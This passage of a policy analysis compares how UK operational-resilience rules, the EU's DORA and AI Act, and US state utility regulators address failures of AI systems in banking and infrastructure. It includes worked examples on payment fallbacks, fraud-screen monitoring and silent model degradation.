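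Speed also matters in an overload, where retries can add to the queue every minute. An agent could limit incoming requests within seconds while engineers look for the cause, and the engineers could relax the limit later. Deleting a database is almost never that urgent, so the agent can wait for somebody to approve it.

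## Regulation that assumes systems will fail

A safety case sets out why a system should not cause serious harm. British financial regulators require firms to plan for important services to fail anyway. Under their operational resilience rules, which took effect in March 2022, a firm must set a limit on how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, and must show that it can restore the service before disruption reaches that limit.

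Two regulators apply these rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, is mainly concerned with disruption that could threaten the firm or the financial system. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is concerned with harm to customers and markets, and its *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* also applies to payment services. A large bank answers to both regulators and may need two limits for the same service.

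### How the British rules work

Under the FCA's rules, a firm has to:

1. identify its important business services, such as sending payments, and review the list at least once a year;
2. set an impact tolerance for each one;
3. map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs;
4. test whether it can stay within the tolerance during a severe but plausible disruption;
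5. repair the weaknesses that tests and real incidents expose.

The PRA requires every impact tolerance to include a length of time, and firms can add other limits, such as a number of interrupted payments. Firms must assume that a disruption will happen and ignore its cause and probability. The tolerance is therefore useful even when nobody has foreseen the failure. For example, a bank can know that customers will be in trouble if their wages arrive two days late without predicting that a corrupted database will cause the delay.

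Mapping covers systems that customers never see. The PRA gives the example of a trade that cannot go ahead until the firm's risk department clears it, so the clearance process is part of the trading service. By the same reasoning, a learned model that screens payments for fraud is part of the payment service.

The PRA does not accept a complicated business model as a good reason for breaching a tolerance, and firms must stay within their tolerances even when they rely on suppliers. But it accepts that rapid technological change may leave a firm temporarily unable to stay within them. This allowance could become a generous exception for firms that adopt AI quickly.

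### A payday test

Suppose a bank sends 50,000 payments an hour on the morning of payday. The tolerance it has set allows it to run below half its normal rate for at most four hours and to have at most 130,000 payments waiting at any time. The FCA wants tolerances to reflect peak demand, so the bank tests its tolerance on a simulated payday.

At 8 a.m. in the test, the data used by the fraud screen become corrupted and the bank holds every payment. Staff need until 2 p.m. to restore the data. If they wait until then, the bank sends no payments for six hours and 300,000 pile up, so it breaches both parts of the tolerance.

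The bank also has a fallback, an older set of rules with some manual checking, which can handle 30,000 payments an hour. Staff take 90 minutes to switch to it. By then 75,000 payments are waiting, and the queue grows by 20,000 an hour for four and a half hours, to 165,000. The bank meets the four-hour limit but exceeds the limit on waiting payments. To meet both, it could raise the fallback's capacity to about 38,000 payments an hour or make the switch within 20 minutes.

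These results would be the same if a supplier's outage or a bad model update had disabled the screen for just as long, so the bank learns how large its fallback must be without listing every way the screen could fail.

### What the tests can miss

The tolerance applies whatever the cause of a disruption, but someone still has to choose the test scenarios. The FCA makes this less dependent on imagination by listing mostly things a firm could lose: critical data, key people, facilities, technology or a supplier's services. A firm that practises working without each of these has prepared for many causes. It may still miss combinations of losses, or a recovery that causes new failures, as happened at AWS in October 2025.

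The tolerance applies to one disruption at a time, because the PRA tells firms not to consider how often disruptions are likely to occur. A bank with a four-hour tolerance could lose its payment service for three hours every week, or 156 hours a year, without breaching the tolerance, though it might breach other rules.

Staff facing a deadline may also be tempted to restore a service too soon. The PRA recognises that continuing a service may do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm can't be sure that its data are correct. It does not want tolerances to force firms into inappropriate actions. The FCA allows a degraded service when the benefits outweigh the harm of staying closed. These provisions are sensible, but staff must still make a difficult judgement under pressure.

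Outsiders have little evidence of how well the rules work. The FCA expects firms to report any failure to meet a tolerance, and firms must keep their self-assessments for at least six years and hand them over on request. The FCA's resilience rules do not require firms to publish these reports or self-assessments. When Lloyds and Halifax customers lost online banking for several hours during the AWS outage, the public could not tell whether the banks had stayed within their tolerances.

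### The EU's version

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, points out that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information technology under DORA, so the firm must test it, report its incidents and manage its suppliers as it would for any other IT system.

DORA is more prescriptive about testing than the British rules. Most firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Firms that regulators select must also hire testers to imitate real attackers at least every three years. Imitating attacks prepares firms well for a hacker but does little to prepare them for a model that gradually gets worse, because that kind of failure involves no attacker.

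Its reporting deadlines are also tighter. A firm normally has four hours to notify its regulator after classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send an update within 72 hours of the first notice and a final report about a month later. The FCA sets no such timetable in its resilience rules. But DORA's deadlines start only when somebody notices the incident, so a model can make bad decisions for months before any deadline applies.

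DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and to plan how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical function. EU authorities can oversee the most important suppliers directly, and British regulators can now do the same with four large cloud companies. Shelby wants firms to assess AI model suppliers in the same way, because a bank may use one model in several services without treating any single use as critical.

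### Available and wrong

Shelby's main objection to resilience regulation is that it can miss silent degradation, because firms usually treat a disruption as an outage with a beginning and an end. In his example, a loan-approval model makes worse decisions as the lender starts serving a new kind of customer, but the model never goes down and the lender never records a breach.

The lost-service measure shows how much an availability test can miss. Let a be the share of requests that the model answers and c the share of those answers that are correct. If a₀ and c₀ are the normal values, the share of normal service that customers receive is

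$$Q = \frac{a\,c}{a_0\,c_0}$$

Suppose the loan model always answers and its decisions are normally right 96% of the time, but its accuracy drops to 88% for ten days before anyone notices. Q falls to 0.88/0.96, or about 92%, and the loss over 240 hours is 20 service-hours. A complete outage of 20 hours would last five times as long as a four-hour tolerance allows, but the drop in accuracy would not count at all towards a tolerance based on uptime. The measure may also understate the harm, since a wrongly approved loan can be worse for a customer than a delayed decision.

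The objection is fair, but the regulators give firms more room to address correctness than Shelby suggests. The PRA lets firms add other quantities to the time limit, and the FCA tells them to consider data integrity when setting tolerances and to test for corrupted data. A bank could therefore set a tolerance for wrong answers today, but nothing clearly requires it to, and a model can draw bad conclusions from intact data.

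### A fraud screen that stops screening

In August 2025, German banks reportedly blocked direct debits from the payments company PayPal after its screen for fraudulent debits failed. A direct debit lets a company take money from a customer's bank account, so if the screen stops blocking fraudulent debits, the company can keep collecting money quickly and reliably when it should not. It is unclear whether PayPal's screen used machine learning, so the episode is better evidence about monitoring than about AI. A sudden failure like this is also easier to detect than Shelby's gradual drift.

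Uptime would be a poor guide to such a failure, because debits would still be going through. The screen's rejection rate is a better measure. Suppose a payment company handles 1,400 debits a minute and its screen normally rejects 0.5%, or seven a minute. If rejections are independent, the chance of seeing none in three minutes is e⁻²¹, less than one in a billion. An alarm that goes off after three minutes without a rejection would catch a failed screen within three minutes. At night, when there are fewer debits, the company would need a longer window.

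The company could not tell from the rejection rate if the screen was still rejecting seven debits a minute but picking the wrong ones. To detect this, it could mix in fraudulent test debits, making sure that none of them can move real money. Suppose it sends 200 an hour and the screen normally catches 90%. The number caught would vary by chance, but would usually be between about 172 and 188. If the screen caught only 140, something would almost certainly be wrong.

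But these test cases come from known kinds of fraud. Criminals may invent a new method that the screen misses while still catching every test case. The company would then have to wait for customers to dispute the payments, which could take weeks.

Once the fault is detected, the company and the banks still have to decide what to do with the debits. In an hour, a working screen would reject 420 of 84,000 debits. Blocking everything stops those 420 but also delays more than 83,000 others. If the company has kept an older set of rules that catches 60% of what the screen catches, it can stop about 250 of the 420 and let most legitimate payments through. Banks receiving the debits from outside can't do this without a screen of their own, so a complete block may be their only quick defence.

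### Shelby's remedy and its limits

Shelby proposes that firms extend their impact tolerances to cover correctness. A firm would monitor changes in the model's inputs, check the model's answers against test cases, and decide beforehand how bad the answers can get before the model counts as having failed. The payment company might set a limit of 30 minutes on collecting debits while its screen catches fewer than 75% of the test frauds. This tolerance still includes a length of time, so it meets the PRA's requirement.

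Breaching that threshold should trigger a fallback. Shelby divides AI systems into those a firm can replace with another model, those it can replace with a reduced service, and those with no workable alternative. He wants firms to focus most on critical services that depend on the third kind. One of his examples is a bank that replaces its rules for monitoring transactions with a learned model and then discards the rules. Maintaining the old rules would cost money every year, but it would give the bank something to switch to.

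Shelby is especially sceptical of fallbacks that exist only on paper. Suppose a bank's AI assistant answers 8,000 of its 10,000 daily customer queries, and the bank cuts its call centre until staff can answer only 3,000. The bank's plan may still name the call centre as the fallback, but if the assistant failed, 7,000 queries a day would go unanswered. He argues that human oversight counts as a control only if the people are on duty, still know how to do the work, and practise it.

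Shelby acknowledges that his remedy is harder to apply to a model that a firm rents from another company. The supplier may change the model without notice, and the firm cannot inspect the model's internal workings. The firm can still detect changes in the answers by sending test cases through the same connection as its ordinary requests, but the results will not show why the answers changed.

A more serious problem is that a firm may learn too late whether a decision was right. A lender, for example, learns that a loan was a mistake only when the borrower stops paying, perhaps two years later. Until then it can only compare new applicants with those in the training data, and a change in applicants does not prove that its decisions have got worse. Shelby's worked examples are invented, and he has not tested his framework in a firm.

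### Infrastructure under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do, whichever industry uses them. According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), the Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one whose failure could endanger people or property.

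The definition leaves out many of the systems that infrastructure relies on. Software that decides whether to disconnect an overloaded power line would probably qualify. The operator of a demand-forecasting model could argue that the model does not qualify, because reserves and protective equipment keep people safe when the forecast is wrong. The infrastructure category does not mention airlines or share trading. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so a payment company's fraud screen would normally fall outside that category even if it used a learned model.

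Companies that supply high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their working lives. This resembles using safety performance indicators, although the Act does not require a threshold for each claim in a safety case. Operators must also monitor the systems they use, and stop using one if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

The Act as adopted in 2024 sets three deadlines for reporting serious incidents:

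| Incident | Latest report after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The word "irreversible" could exclude many disruptions. Spain restored its grid within 16 hours of the Iberian blackout, so a similar blackout caused by AI might not meet the two-day category. Any deaths or serious damage would still require a report under other categories. Causes also take time to establish, and the explanation of the American ground stop in November 2026 was still changing more than two weeks later. The Act sensibly allows an incomplete first report.

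Few of these duties apply to infrastructure yet. Shelby describes a provisional May 2026 agreement to delay them, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the delay became law on 27 July. The duties for infrastructure safety components now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028.

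The original Act also exempted most high-risk systems already in service when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. If the same exemption applies to the new dates, a utility that installs a system in mid-2027 could stay outside the rules for years. This would depend largely on whether retraining the model each year counted as a significant change.

### Four kinds of human oversight

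The AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but does not specify how much control a person should have at a given moment. Sharma and Pursiainen propose four arrangements. In full automation, software acts by itself within fixed safety limits. Under supervision, it acts while a person watches and can take over. With approval, a person must agree to each important action before the software takes it. Under human command, people set the goals and limits, and decide what to give up in a crisis.

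They argue that operators should switch between these arrangements as conditions change. Full automation suits balancing a grid within milliseconds, because people are too slow. Restoring a failed service needs human approval, because a mistake could do serious damage. Their sector-specific recommendations concern robots, drones and vehicles.

| Sector | Routine work | Emergencies or serious consequences |
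|---|---|---|
| Energy | Supervision or approval | Command |
| Transport | Supervision | Approval or command |
| Water and digital infrastructure | Supervision | Approval |
| Hospitals | Approval | Command |
| Food and farming | Supervision | Approval |
| Space and other harsh environments | Full automation or supervision | Command |

The proposal is based on a literature review and has not been tested. It is of little use to banks, which use robots mostly to guard buildings.

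The advice for transport looks risky after Waymo's experience in San Francisco. If every car needs more human approval during an emergency, requests rise just when staff are busiest. In the blackout, it would have been more useful to have a person command the whole fleet, because one early decision to park the cars would have replaced hundreds of separate approvals.

Switching between arrangements also requires someone to recognise that conditions have changed, and staff had only seconds to do so in the Iberian blackout. A rule that gives people more control in a crisis helps only if they know the crisis has begun and have time to act. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge a related problem, that a stream of AI-generated alerts can overload the people who are supposed to intervene.

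### American utilities and their regulators

American state regulators are at an earlier stage, finding out what AI their utilities use. On 24 March 2026, a member of Arizona's utility regulator opened an inquiry. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) describes the inquiry as a way to explore how AI could help deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably, so it is at least as much about adopting AI as about controlling it.

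New York has gone further. On 17 September its Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report twice a year on how they use AI. The order covers gas, water and electric companies (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities use the technology to inspect equipment, model outages and serve customers, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. One official described a possible failure or misconfiguration of AI as a new category of risk for the commission to consider.

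Utilities had 60 days to file their first reports, which puts the deadline in mid-November 2026. National Grid, one of the affected companies, said it would provide the inventory. The commission plans to use the reports to decide what further regulation is needed, but it is too early to know whether they will be detailed enough.

Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked their state's regulator for a similar review in October. Keller (2026), in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, reports that they cited statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) lists the information they want, including each system's details, human oversight and outside suppliers, and whether utilities use AI in metering or power-plant maintenance.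 The petition by itself places no duty on the utilities.

An inventory can reveal a shared dependency that no single utility would notice, although it cannot detect a failure or restore power. If four utilities each report that they use the same supplier's outage model, the regulator learns that one bad update could mislead all four during the same storm, and can ask whether they also share a fallback. British banks must similarly start by mapping what their services depend on, but they must then test whether they can cope with losing any of those things.

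### What each set of rules requires

The British rules and DORA put the most weight on recovery, while the AI Act puts more on monitoring the AI system itself.

| Rules | Detecting failures | Fallback | Recovery tests | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK resilience rules | No explicit duty to check a model's answers | Needed in practice to stay within tolerance | Regularly, and after major changes | To the regulator |
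| DORA | Firms must detect unusual activity and technical faults | Continuity plans, and exit plans for key suppliers | At least yearly for critical functions | Major incidents, to the regulator |
| EU AI Act, infrastructure duties from December 2027 | Monitoring throughout the system's life | Human oversight, with backups as one option | No regular test of restoring the service | Serious incidents, to the authorities |
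| New York's order | None | None | None | Reports twice a year |

There is little public evidence that any of these rules shortens failures. The AI Act's infrastructure duties have not taken effect, and New York's reports are new. The British rules and DORA are older, but firms send most of the relevant information to regulators privately. Even a fall in outages would not prove that the rules work, because firms might have improved their systems anyway, and serious failures are rare enough that a few years without one could be luck.

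Recovery drills would give better evidence sooner. A regulator could ask every firm to switch off one important model without warning staff, then record how long staff took to notice, how much service the firm kept running and when service returned to normal. If those figures improved from year to year, the rules would probably be helping. New York could start by asking utilities to add the date and result of the last drill to each entry in their inventories.
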